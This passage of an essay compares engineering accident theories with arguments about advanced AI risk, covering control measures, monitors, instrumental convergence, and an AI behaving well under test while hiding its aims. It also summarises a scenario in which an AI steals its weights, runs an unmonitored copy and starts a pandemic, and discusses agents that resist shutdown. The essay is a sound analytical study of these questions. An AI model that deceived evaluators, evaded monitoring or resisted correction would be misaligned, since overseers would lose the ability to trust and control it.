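Perrow's critics, known as high-reliability theorists, point to organisations that run dangerous machinery for years with very few accidents. In Ding's summary, they draw on studies of the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. The crews defer to whoever has the most expertise, whatever their rank, and study their failures closely. They also shift authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires, which directly addresses Perrow's dilemma.

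Ding notes that many of these studies covered operations, such as non-combat flying, in which the organisation protected safety from competing goals. An AI company hurrying to release a product before its rivals does not protect safety in this way, though it could still adopt some of the Navy's practices.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the observation that accidents can happen even when no part breaks. Her discipline, system safety, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers identify the limits within which a system must stay and who or what keeps it there, which may be a pilot, a program, a manager or a regulator. Each of these controllers needs feedback and an accurate picture of what the system is doing, and an accident can follow if one acts wrongly, too late or not at all.

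Aviation offers some support for this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its specification. They trace the failures to the requirements, where engineers decided what the system had to do and which dangers it had to withstand. Their example is MCAS, the software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

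The same reasoning applies to AI outside the cockpit. Bianchi and colleagues mention an automated system in India that denied food rations to a man who later starved. Investigators looking for a broken part would examine only the program. Leveson's method would have them ask who could overrule it, how the applicant could reach that person, and how officials would learn that the program was wrongly refusing people. A more accurate program would refuse fewer people by mistake, but it would not provide an appeal. Such safeguards depend on the welfare office and the law as much as on the software.

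Ding, a political scientist, thinks that Perrow and the high-reliability theorists both start their analysis too late. They concentrate on what happens after an armed force begins using a system, but engineers make most of the decisions that affect safety years earlier. American defence contractors have usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which they set the requirements at the start and let operators try the product only near the end, when fundamental changes cost too much.

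His strongest example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly registered that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height. RCA did not include it, so crews had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic themselves during combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page report of the official investigation did not mention RCA.

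Ding finds a similar history behind the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The McCain's crew steered by touch screen. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision, and learned that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The case also counts against the high-reliability theorists, who value an experienced operator's freedom to depart from procedure. The captain, who could not understand some of the automated functions, had been running the system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards.

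For contrast, Ding describes the flight-planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked with users throughout, and when the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the developers fixed it within 12 hours.

Ding makes a good case that acquisition mattered in each accident, but he does not show that it explains military accidents in general better than the other theories do. All four cases are American, and the one success lasted only 17 days, and an error in it would have had less serious consequences than one in a missile launch. He acknowledges that several causes overlapped in every accident, and says he does not mean to devalue the other theories. He also argues that poor acquisition is often why armed forces end up with complex, tightly coupled systems, which would make it a cause of the conditions that Perrow blames for accidents.

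AI developers may know even less than RCA did about how customers will use their products. RCA knew that it was building for a warship, but the developer of a general-purpose language model may not know whether a given customer will use it to write advertisements or to advise nurses.

### Safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades assessing safety-critical software, base their argument on this problem. For something like an autopilot, engineers traditionally start by describing the environment and what the system must do there. They look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that the requirements cover the hazards. Then they specify how the system will work, verify that it works that way, and assemble the evidence into a written argument that it is safe enough to use.

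Much of this does not work for AI. Engineers struggle to specify and verify any trained system because they lack detailed knowledge of how it works. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do the earlier steps either, because the hazards depend on where people use the model. The companies that build applications have to do that work, and Bloomfield and Rushby think these companies should ask which facts about a model would help them most.

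They advise designers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI" by treating the model as an untrusted black box and putting checks around it. In a self-driving car, a separate program can guard against dangerous actions while the car is moving. If that program needs its own AI to see the road, it should differ from the main system so that the two are less likely to share a fault. For high-risk uses, they want governments to encourage or require outside monitoring, separation between components, and mechanisms that leave the system in a safe state when it fails.

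They scorn attempts to make the model itself trustworthy. A language model generates its answers rather than looking them up, so in their terms everything it produces is a "hallucination", and further training merely suppresses the harmful and useless ones. Such training is bound to be imperfect because there are a huge number of defects, each of them rare. In their 2024 paper, they liken relying on adjustments to the model to a fox guarding the henhouse, although a year later they describe improvements to the model as welcome and necessary, but insufficient.

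The approach works best where a system has a definite purpose, because its designers can then list what might go wrong and build a guard against it. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the approach is much harder to apply to an AI agent that does general office work, where nobody can easily state what a correct result would be. This limitation is serious here because, of their examples, such agents are the most similar to advanced AI.

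They also consider existential threats remote and call the attention paid to them a distraction. They argue that current technology is a long way from real intelligence, and that humanity owes its power more to cooperation, society and culture than to intelligence. Both claims are disputable, but the case for outside checks does not depend on either. Someone who expected much more capable AI soon would have more reason to want such checks and to ask whether they would work.

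### AI as normal technology

The most developed version of the optimistic view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society too, though over decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

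Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating capability, which is what an AI system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A crude program that controls a dam has more power than a system that is brilliant at planning but can only give advice. The fear is that rising capability will lead to rising power, and then to loss of control. Many researchers assume that very capable systems will inevitably gain power, so they try to ensure that the systems' goals will not lead them to misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they want to stop it from turning into power.

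This is why they think both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment. A model has little effect until an organisation builds it into a product and people act on the results, and problems can be found at each stage. They describe a tool from Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the signs it learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use for an early warning.

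Most of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor propose are old. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. Circuit breakers halt it once it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges now halt trading after a sudden fall in prices. Under the rule of least privilege, a program receives only the access that its task requires, so an assistant that drafts letters could not pay bills. Auditors examine a system before its release and at intervals afterwards, and monitors check for unusual behaviour while it runs. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person either starts approving decisions without scrutiny or loses out to a faster and less safe competitor.

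They expect companies to take some precautions out of self-interest. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence after taking greater risks. They give social media as a counterexample. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms have done, and neither the market nor regulators have corrected the companies' behaviour. Harm will be easy to trace in some uses of AI and hard to trace in others.

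Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual pressures. This excludes the false nuclear alarms, the Patriot shootdowns, and most of what worries Maas and Scharre. Narayanan and Kapoor are most confident about areas where institutions act slowly or everyone wants safety, which are close to the two exceptions that Maas allowed. The optimists and pessimists therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Their remaining disagreement is about competition in civilian markets. Narayanan and Kapoor think badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable, while Maas expects rivalry to push companies into using systems that aren't ready.

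Two parts of the argument look vulnerable even in civilian use. First, the line between development and deployment blurs when a company lets an unreleased model write and run code on the company's network, because the model then has some power before any customer or regulator has seen it. Second, the people who decide how much power to give a system usually profit from giving it more. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to let AI complete large tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation", but they trust that the added danger will deter people from giving in to it.

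### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They say that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In both cases, they think that chance limits performance and that skilled people are already near the limit. Chess is different because speed of calculation gives a computer an enormous advantage.

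The prediction about persuasion is hard to test because it applies only to acts against a person's self-interest. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* measured, among other things, how well language models persuade people. In some of its tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, so they had nothing to lose. In others they had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus that they were asked to give to charity, and people often donate willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that such results show whether AI could talk somebody into a dangerous act. A direct test would ask people to do something they had good reason to refuse, such as handing over a password.

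Suppose an AI system raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers could. That would not contradict the prediction as worded, because the donors need not have acted against their own interests. But the reasoning behind it would look weaker, since no system could beat the fundraisers by a wide margin if they were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve. People might still resist much harder when their own interests are at stake, but that is a narrower claim than saying that human persuaders are near the limit in general.

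The prediction matters to the rest of the essay because an AI system might persuade the people who audit, monitor and manage it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control will be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

Persuasion experiments provide almost no evidence about the forecasting prediction. Testing it would require AI systems and trained teams to answer the same questions about elections, wars or treaties before anyone knew the outcome. High scores in mathematics or programming have no bearing on it, and beating untrained members of the public would not be enough. The prediction is also imprecise about calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and many people are not. Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much allowance to make for this known weakness, so the two sides could dispute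 a narrow win for AI that came from better calibration alone.

### Do engineering methods carry over?

Safety engineers and alignment researchers disagree about how much of this older knowledge will still apply to advanced AI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI took the engineers' side in posts on Twitter in 2021 and 2022. He described the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices as one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. He wanted hundreds of pages of specifications for how AI should behave in each area of use and how much error to tolerate.

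Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The engineers first established exactly what a device had to do and under what conditions. They built models that predicted its performance from the properties of its components. Then they tested the device and, even if it passed, compared large numbers of measurements with the predictions, since any mismatch could reveal something they had failed to understand.

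Byrnes thinks the process fails for advanced AI at the very beginning, because the system's owners could not specify its correct behaviour in advance. A company might want an AI system to found and run a business as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because the idea did not exist until Bezos and his staff developed it. Similarly, the AI would be valuable because it would do things its owners had not thought of.

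He does not think engineers' standards are excessive. The solar probe's sensor had to work on its first visit to the sun, and he believes advanced AI will have to behave well the first time it has a chance to seize lasting power. He considers a deep understanding of the system, and tests that could expose gaps in that understanding, the bare minimum. He admits he does not know how to achieve them, but suspects that a useful specification would describe the AI's motives rather than its actions.

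One reader suggested that Leveson's methods could avoid the problem, because they require engineers to specify only the outcomes they must prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Byrnes had anticipated a similar proposal. He argued that an AI that obeyed the letter of a list of prohibitions would find loopholes, however long the list was. If the AI obeyed the spirit of the list, the single entry "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

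Byrnes's objection is a good answer to Achiam but a weaker one to Leveson. She relies on limits enforced from outside the system. If an AI has no access to a bank account, protecting the money doesn't depend on the AI obeying a rule against emptying it. The objection would still apply if the AI could find another way in, and a company that wanted the AI to run a business would have to give it access to the account.

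Another reader, who had experience building reliable computer networks, pointed out that a data centre would hold many AI systems, so engineers could use some to check others. This helps most if the systems fail independently. If three monitors each miss one dangerous action in a hundred, all three would miss the same action only once in a million times if their failures were independent, but three copies of one model might all miss it once in a hundred because they share a blind spot. Scharre's warning about fleets of identical weapons therefore applies equally to identical monitors.

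A third reader suggested starting with narrower tasks and making a model succeed at each of them 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to proving that a car is safe on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour, when its owner means to drive it fast in cold rain. Success in one setting is evidence about another only if engineers understand the system well enough to predict how the change will affect it, and he does not think gradual progress will solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try AI in less critical settings before trusting it with more, which would help if each step resembled the one before. Even if somebody worked out how to engineer advanced AI to the standard of a space probe, Byrnes thinks AI companies lack the ability, the culture and the time to do it, and generally the desire.

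## The view that advanced AI is a new kind of hazard

Byrnes worried that an advanced AI system would look for loopholes in the limits its engineers set. None of the older machines did that. For example, MCAS, the software in the two Boeing crashes, had no other way to move the tail once the pilots cut the power. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this difference matters most, because a system that resists correction could defeat safeguards designed for machines that only break.

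The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in a 2012 paper and then in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, make it in its starkest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, and they do not claim that anyone has built it. Their argument has five steps:

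1. Engineers train an advanced AI system instead of writing its behaviour as rules.
2. Training can leave the system with aims that its makers did not choose.
3. A capable agent with almost any aim has a reason to keep operating and to gain resources.
4. An agent that understands its overseers has a reason to behave well while they are testing it.
5. An agent more capable than its overseers could prevent them from correcting it.

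### Behaviour that comes from training

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of their book, quotes their explanation that training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, by calculating for each one whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have made the correct output more likely. Engineers choose this procedure but not the individual weights.

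The argument assumes that superintelligence will come from methods like these. Critics mostly accept this assumption but question whether engineers would be as helpless as the argument suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares liken training to evolution. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) points out that no engineer oversaw evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, run clever tests and make changes.

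In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of his reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky argues that developers can reward or penalise what a model visibly does, but have no general method for putting a particular property inside it or checking that the property is there.

This does separate AI from older software. After the crashes, Boeing's engineers could find the rule that relied on a single sensor and rewrite it. A developer whose model behaves badly usually has to train it further and then test whether that fixed the problem. But developers train spam filters in much the same way, so the difference is not dangerous in itself.

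### Aims that nobody chose

An "aim" in this argument requires no feelings. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps as if it wanted to win, and Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in that sense. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, likewise reject the complaint that the argument attributes human malice to machines. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose anthill is on land that engineers plan to flood for a hydroelectric project, without any malice toward the ants.

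Grey and Segerie separate two ways a system could acquire the wrong aim. Its developers may reward the wrong thing, as they did with the racing boat, or they may reward the right thing while the system learns to pursue something else that happened to go with it during training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys. The agent also acquired the aim of collecting keys, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of them, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the human taste for ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from the fact that evolution favoured people who ate nutritious food.

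Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen but doubts that they will be large enough to support the argument. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires a system that cares very little about whether humans keep control of their future, or that would sacrifice that control for something it cares about more. He notes that many of the known examples come from very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Then he asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that this would cause unnecessary harm.

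The usual reply is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that a system's intelligence and its goals are logically independent. A system could therefore understand human values perfectly and pursue something else, just as a fraudster may know the law better than his victims do. GPT-4o's answer is thus good evidence that it understood the question, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do with the means to act. Yet the thesis shows only that a highly intelligent system with terrible aims is possible, not how often training would produce one, and Thorstad is right that nobody has demonstrated misalignment of the size the argument requires.

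A more awkward possibility for the argument is that AI systems will not have steady aims at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues calculated what share of a model's total error came from variance, the scatter between attempts, rather than bias, the part of the error that repeats each time. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors follow no pattern scores close to 1.

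Hägele and colleagues tested four models or families of models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Within one family, bigger models failed more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they failed at least as erratically as smaller ones, though this last trend was noisy. The researchers expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. If they are right, Perrow's theory would describe it better than Bostrom's.

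The result is evidence against the simple picture of AI relentlessly pursuing one goal, but it does not rule out dangerous aims. The paper measures the share of error due to variance, which can rise even while both bias and variance fall. If a model's squared bias and variance are each 5, and a better model cuts them to 1 and 3, the share due to variance rises from 50% to 75%. Hägele and colleagues also found that errors became less erratic when they combined several attempts or allowed more reasoning. Companies that sell agents for long tasks have a strong incentive to make them behave consistently, and the same techniques could also make an agent pursue a wrong aim more consistently.

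### From almost any aim to power

The argument that an AI with goals would seek power depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the standard example that you cannot fetch the coffee if you are dead. Similarly, an agent that wants to make paperclips won't make many if someone changes its goal to destroying them, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Money, computers and information would help with either task.

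Tarsney makes the idea precise by supposing that an observer knows nothing about an agent's final goals and treats them as drawn at random, without favouring any outcome over another. A goal is convergent if most agents with final goals drawn this way would pursue it.

In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to outcome A, and the other lets it choose between B and C. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the three, it will take the second door two times out of three. With n outcomes behind the second door, the probability that it takes that door is n/(n + 1). On the same assumption, if shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on gives the agent a choice of 99 others, it will stay on 99 times in 100.

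That figure assumes that an agent that stays on can bring about whichever outcome it likes. If it could influence almost nothing, staying on would give it little advantage. Many real choices are also between options that can't be clearly ranked by power. For example, whether a laboratory or a newspaper would make an agent more powerful depends on what it wants to do. Tarsney proves that such gaps in the ranking are unavoidable, and concludes that the idea contains some truth but may predict little about most choices. It should predict more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because such power serves almost any goal.

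Thorstad objects that supporters fail to distinguish three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent would therefore seek power, and that it would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about power-seeking, the best known by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, but Thorstad thinks these theorems do not establish the third claim either.

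*The Veto Variable (2026)* relies on instrumental convergence but reports a related doubt. The philosopher Gallow found that agents would tend to protect their existing desires and keep their options open, but he put the odds that an agent's choices favour its own survival at no better than even. The paper concedes that an agent with a reason to seek power will not necessarily seek it.

These objections refute the claim that instrumental convergence proves disaster by itself. They are weaker against the whole argument, because scruples keep Thorstad from robbing the bank, and whether an AI system would have anything like them depends on what its training produced. If its aims were close enough to human ones, it would have reasons to stop. If they were not, the fact that most people don't rob banks would be little reason to expect the system to show similar restraint.

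### Good behaviour under test

If developers discovered that an AI agent had the wrong aims, they could retrain it or shut it down, which would stop it from achieving them. An agent that understood this would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer do so. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that such a system could choose its visible behaviour to mislead people, even about how capable it is. Developers could not then determine its aims from its behaviour alone.

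The argument assumes that the agent cares about what happens after the test, recognises that people are testing it, and expects a better opportunity later, none of which is true of a faulty chip. Older software has also behaved well only while being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote a program that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test and reduced its emissions until the test ended. But the engineers devised that deception, and other engineers could find it by measuring the same car's emissions on the road. A system that worked out the trick for itself, without anyone at the company knowing, would be new.

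*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why they distrust safe trials of AI. Suppose you test whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so you learn little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick an AI system into thinking it had a real chance to seize power, but a system that falls for the trick may differ from one that recognises a real opportunity.

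This reasoning is troubling because good behaviour cannot count against it. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a system is deceptive. If a deceptive system would pass every test, a pass should leave their estimate at 10%. But if they run five independent tests, each with an even chance of exposing deception, and the system passes all five, their estimate should fall to about 0.3%. Passing tests can therefore reassure inspectors only if they accept that a deceptive system would sometimes fail.

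Kraus thinks some slips are likely and useful. Fast, cheap language models could continuously check an AI agent's memories, messages and other output for signs of a plot. He also questions whether there is a sharp divide between systems too weak to be dangerous and systems too strong to control. If abilities grow gradually, clumsy attempts at deception should appear before competent ones. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that even with gradual growth, methods that work on weak systems must still work on powerful ones. This is correct, but gradual growth would give developers evidence of where their methods were starting to fail, provided they were looking for it and were willing to stop.

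### Preventing correction

Vold and Harris explain why people might lose control of a more capable AI system by comparing people to gorillas, whose fate depends largely on humans because humans are more intelligent. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell make the same comparison. Vold and Harris add that such a system would be hard to predict. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, it sometimes made winning moves that neither its engineers nor expert players had foreseen.

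A system might get so far ahead through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but Vold and Harris do not think the argument depends on one. People could make the improvements instead, and a system with narrower abilities might be dangerous if it controlled something critical, such as military decisions.

Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, a view Narayanan and Kapoor share. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus thinks people could have done something at each stage to stop it. The company could have protected the weights better, and the laboratories could have protected their equipment better. Even a superintelligence might need a long time to develop new weapons, and it might face billions of other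 capable AI agents as well as billions of people.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book that Sable's route is only an illustration. As Quirk explains, a superintelligence might have many routes and would need only one to work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, whose weapons the riders could not have imagined. They also expect advanced AI systems to cooperate with one another and exclude humans.

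The number of routes to catastrophe matters less if they all share a first step. Almost every plan in the story depends on Sable first running somewhere its developers can't see. If the company prevented that, it would block both the pandemic and the new weapons. This is a reason to spend heavily on a few early barriers, though they might not hold.

Designers might instead build an agent that does not resist being shut down. Yudkowsky reports that his institute looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown, and did not find one. An agent that values its task more than shutdown has a reason to resist, and one that values shutdown more has a reason to make people shut it down. The problem may still have a solution, but nobody had to solve it for a missile-warning computer, because the computer had no preference about being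 switched off.

### What Vold and Harris count as new

Vold and Harris distinguish three ways AI might threaten humanity: the control problem, arms races and weaponisation. They consider only the control problem new, because it did not exist before people began building intelligent systems. Arms races and weaponisation also arose with earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons.

In an AI race, a leading team may need to pause while it works out how to make a system safe, or accept a safer system that runs more slowly. Either choice could hand the lead to a rival. A government might also attack a competitor because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the competitor is about to gain a decisive technology. AI could also serve as a weapon. A malicious person could use it to break into critical infrastructure, and armed drones could make war easier to start. Vold and Harris take these dangers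 seriously, but none of them requires a machine with aims of its own.

The categories overlap in practice. A race makes it more likely that a team will skip the work needed to keep its system under control, so an old kind of pressure could cause the new kind of failure. Vold and Harris also discuss the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's fear that killer drones might learn to operate independently of the people in charge and turn on humanity. They trace this possibility to either hackers, who are an old threat, or a malfunction that leads back to the control problem. In both cases, the drones affect only how much damage results.

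They are much less alarmed than Yudkowsky and Soares. They conclude only that it is possible to build AI that threatens human existence, and they call the probability very low. Yudkowsky and Soares use similar steps to conclude that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The conclusions differ because Yudkowsky and Soares more often move from saying that something can happen to saying that it will. Most of the objections above don't refute the claim that it can happen, which is enough to show that the mechanism would be new but not that it is likely.

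### Space probes, reactors and computer security

In the chapter "A Cursed Problem", Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence alignment with three older engineering problems. They use the comparisons to show how hard alignment would be even if AI had only the difficulties of other technologies.

Engineers cannot fully test a space probe in the conditions it will face, and they cannot bring it back for repair. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would likewise be "not retrievable or correctable once it rises high above us". Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that a space agency that loses a probe can try again with more money and a few more years, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect nobody to survive a failed superintelligence. That is why they attach so much importance to the first critical try.

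A nuclear reactor illustrates speed, self-amplification and narrow margins for error. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If every 100 splits cause 101 more, the reaction grows nearly 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations, but if they cause only 99, it almost dies out. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, points out that nuclear scientists know the exact rate at which a reaction begins to grow out of control. Nobody knows the corresponding point for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also call a system's complexity a curse in its own right, because an engineer who does not understand how a reactor or an AI model works internally is less able to predict its failures.

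In computer security, a strange sequence of inputs that breaks a program is a problem even if ordinary users may never discover it, because an attacker will search for it. A superintelligence trying to escape the limits set by its own developers could search for weaknesses in the same way.

The comparison with computer security is the strongest support for the claim that advanced AI is a new kind of hazard. Probes and reactors can leave engineers little room for error, but they don't look for ways around their safeguards. People who attack computer systems do look for ways around safeguards, as do the programs that carry out their instructions, and until now these have been the only attackers. If the attacker were the system that engineers had built to do useful work, the engineers could not simply keep it out.

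Kraus warns that historical comparisons can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. Reviewers disagree about how well Yudkowsky and Soares use examples in their book, and Collier writes in *More Was Possible* that many of the examples do not quite make sense. Kraus mainly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for leaving three questions unsettled.

Kraus first asks how hard alignment is. Current AI systems might help align their successors, which might then help align the next generation. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI capable of solving the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds this too confident, because a system might provide useful ideas without being able to take over the world.

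Kraus next asks whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, given the obstacles that Sable overcame so easily. Finally, he asks what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and no government has any meaningful AI regulation. Kraus thinks that job losses, scams and attacks involving AI would by then have alarmed the public and led governments to act. The five steps above leave out this possibility, describing the relationship between an agent and its overseers as if the overseers would learn nothing in the meantime.

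### Which features are new

*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, another page on the book's website, answers "Yes". It lists ways superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons, which do not make plans, copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink humanity. Some of the other items concern people. For instance, no venture-backed companies are multiplying the world's nuclear stockpile by ten each year, and physicists agree that nuclear weapons kill people. Governments could change some of this by regulating AI companies.

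Nuclear weapons are also a convenient comparison because they lack several features that other dangers have. A fairer test would include pathogens and computer worms, which are programs that spread from one machine to another.

| Feature | Warning system | Nuclear reactor | Computer worm | Pathogen | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own aims** | No | No | No, only its author's | No | Possible, but disputed |
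| **Adaptation to countermeasures** | No | No | Slight | Yes, by evolution | Possible, by planning |
| **Self-copying** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Possible, with enough access |
| **Generality** | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Self-amplification** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible, but disputed |
| **Irreversibility** | Only through a war | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Possible, but disputed |

In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm that checked whether each computer already had a copy. He expected administrators to fake a "yes", so he made the worm copy itself one time in seven even when it got that answer. That was too often, and many computers slowed until they were useless. Each copy could make more copies, so the infection grew as it spread, but the worm's only defence was the one Morris had written in advance. Pathogens can acquire new defences. Bacteria,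 for example, evolve resistance to antibiotics without planning to, because those that happen to have a helpful mutation survive and multiply.

Reactors and pathogens can permanently harm the people and places they affect, but people have so far contained the damage. On this view, harm from AI would be more completely irreversible, because the system would also prevent anyone from regaining control.

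Four of the six features therefore have clear precedents outside AI, at least in part. Generality is new among automated systems, and a system with its own aims would be new if the disputed steps of the argument are right. The defensible claim is that advanced AI could combine all six features, which no earlier machine or organism in the table does. Whether it would is uncertain, because half the entries in its column depend on abilities and motives that people still argue about.

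### Does a new combination make a new kind?

A new combination of features matters for safety when it defeats precautions that work against the features separately. A combination can be new without mattering much, as with the first camera phone, which joined two familiar devices that each worked as before.

Doctors often treat tuberculosis with several antibiotics at once because resistance mutations arise by chance, and a bacterium that resists one drug is unlikely to resist the others too. An AI agent that understood two safeguards could look for a single action that defeated both, such as persuading the person who managed them. Safeguards that would rarely fail together by chance could then fail from a common cause.

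Some precautions rely on the hazard not adapting to them. Administrators can stop a computer worm by closing the security hole it uses, and a reactor's operators can halt a chain reaction with control rods. An agent with its own aims, wide abilities and the means to copy itself could respond to such measures by finding another hole or interfering with the controls. In that sense, advanced AI with this combination of traits would differ in kind from other automated systems, because adding more of the old safeguards might not be enough.

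An advanced AI system would still have something in common with hostile people. Spies and criminal gangs have their own aims, adapt to countermeasures and use whatever skills they have. They recruit new members and can spend what they steal on stealing more. Banks and intelligence agencies have long experience of limiting what one dishonest employee can do, and much of it should apply to an AI system. Unlike a gang, though, an AI system could add thousands of identical copies of itself in an afternoon and think far faster than the people guarding against it.

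This view depends most on whether the system has aims of its own. Without them, advanced AI would be a very versatile tool that could still cause a catastrophe through malfunction or misuse. Its safeguards would have to withstand accidents and human attackers, as safeguards always have, but not resistance from the system itself.

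## The view that AI matters most inside existing dangerous systems

People who hold the third view expect AI to do much of its harm by entering systems that are already dangerous, so they reject the choice between "AI risk" and "automation risk". AI could contribute to a catastrophe this way without having aims of its own. For example, nuclear weapons could kill millions of people with or without AI, but AI could change the chance that someone fires them by affecting what leaders believe is happening, how long they have to decide, and how safe they feel from a first strike.

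The clearest example is nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, computers, communication links and procedures that a government uses to detect an attack, choose a response and send orders to its forces. Governments have automated parts of it for decades. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that more automation could make nuclear war less or more likely, depending on where armed forces use it and how well people understand it.

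### Where AI could enter

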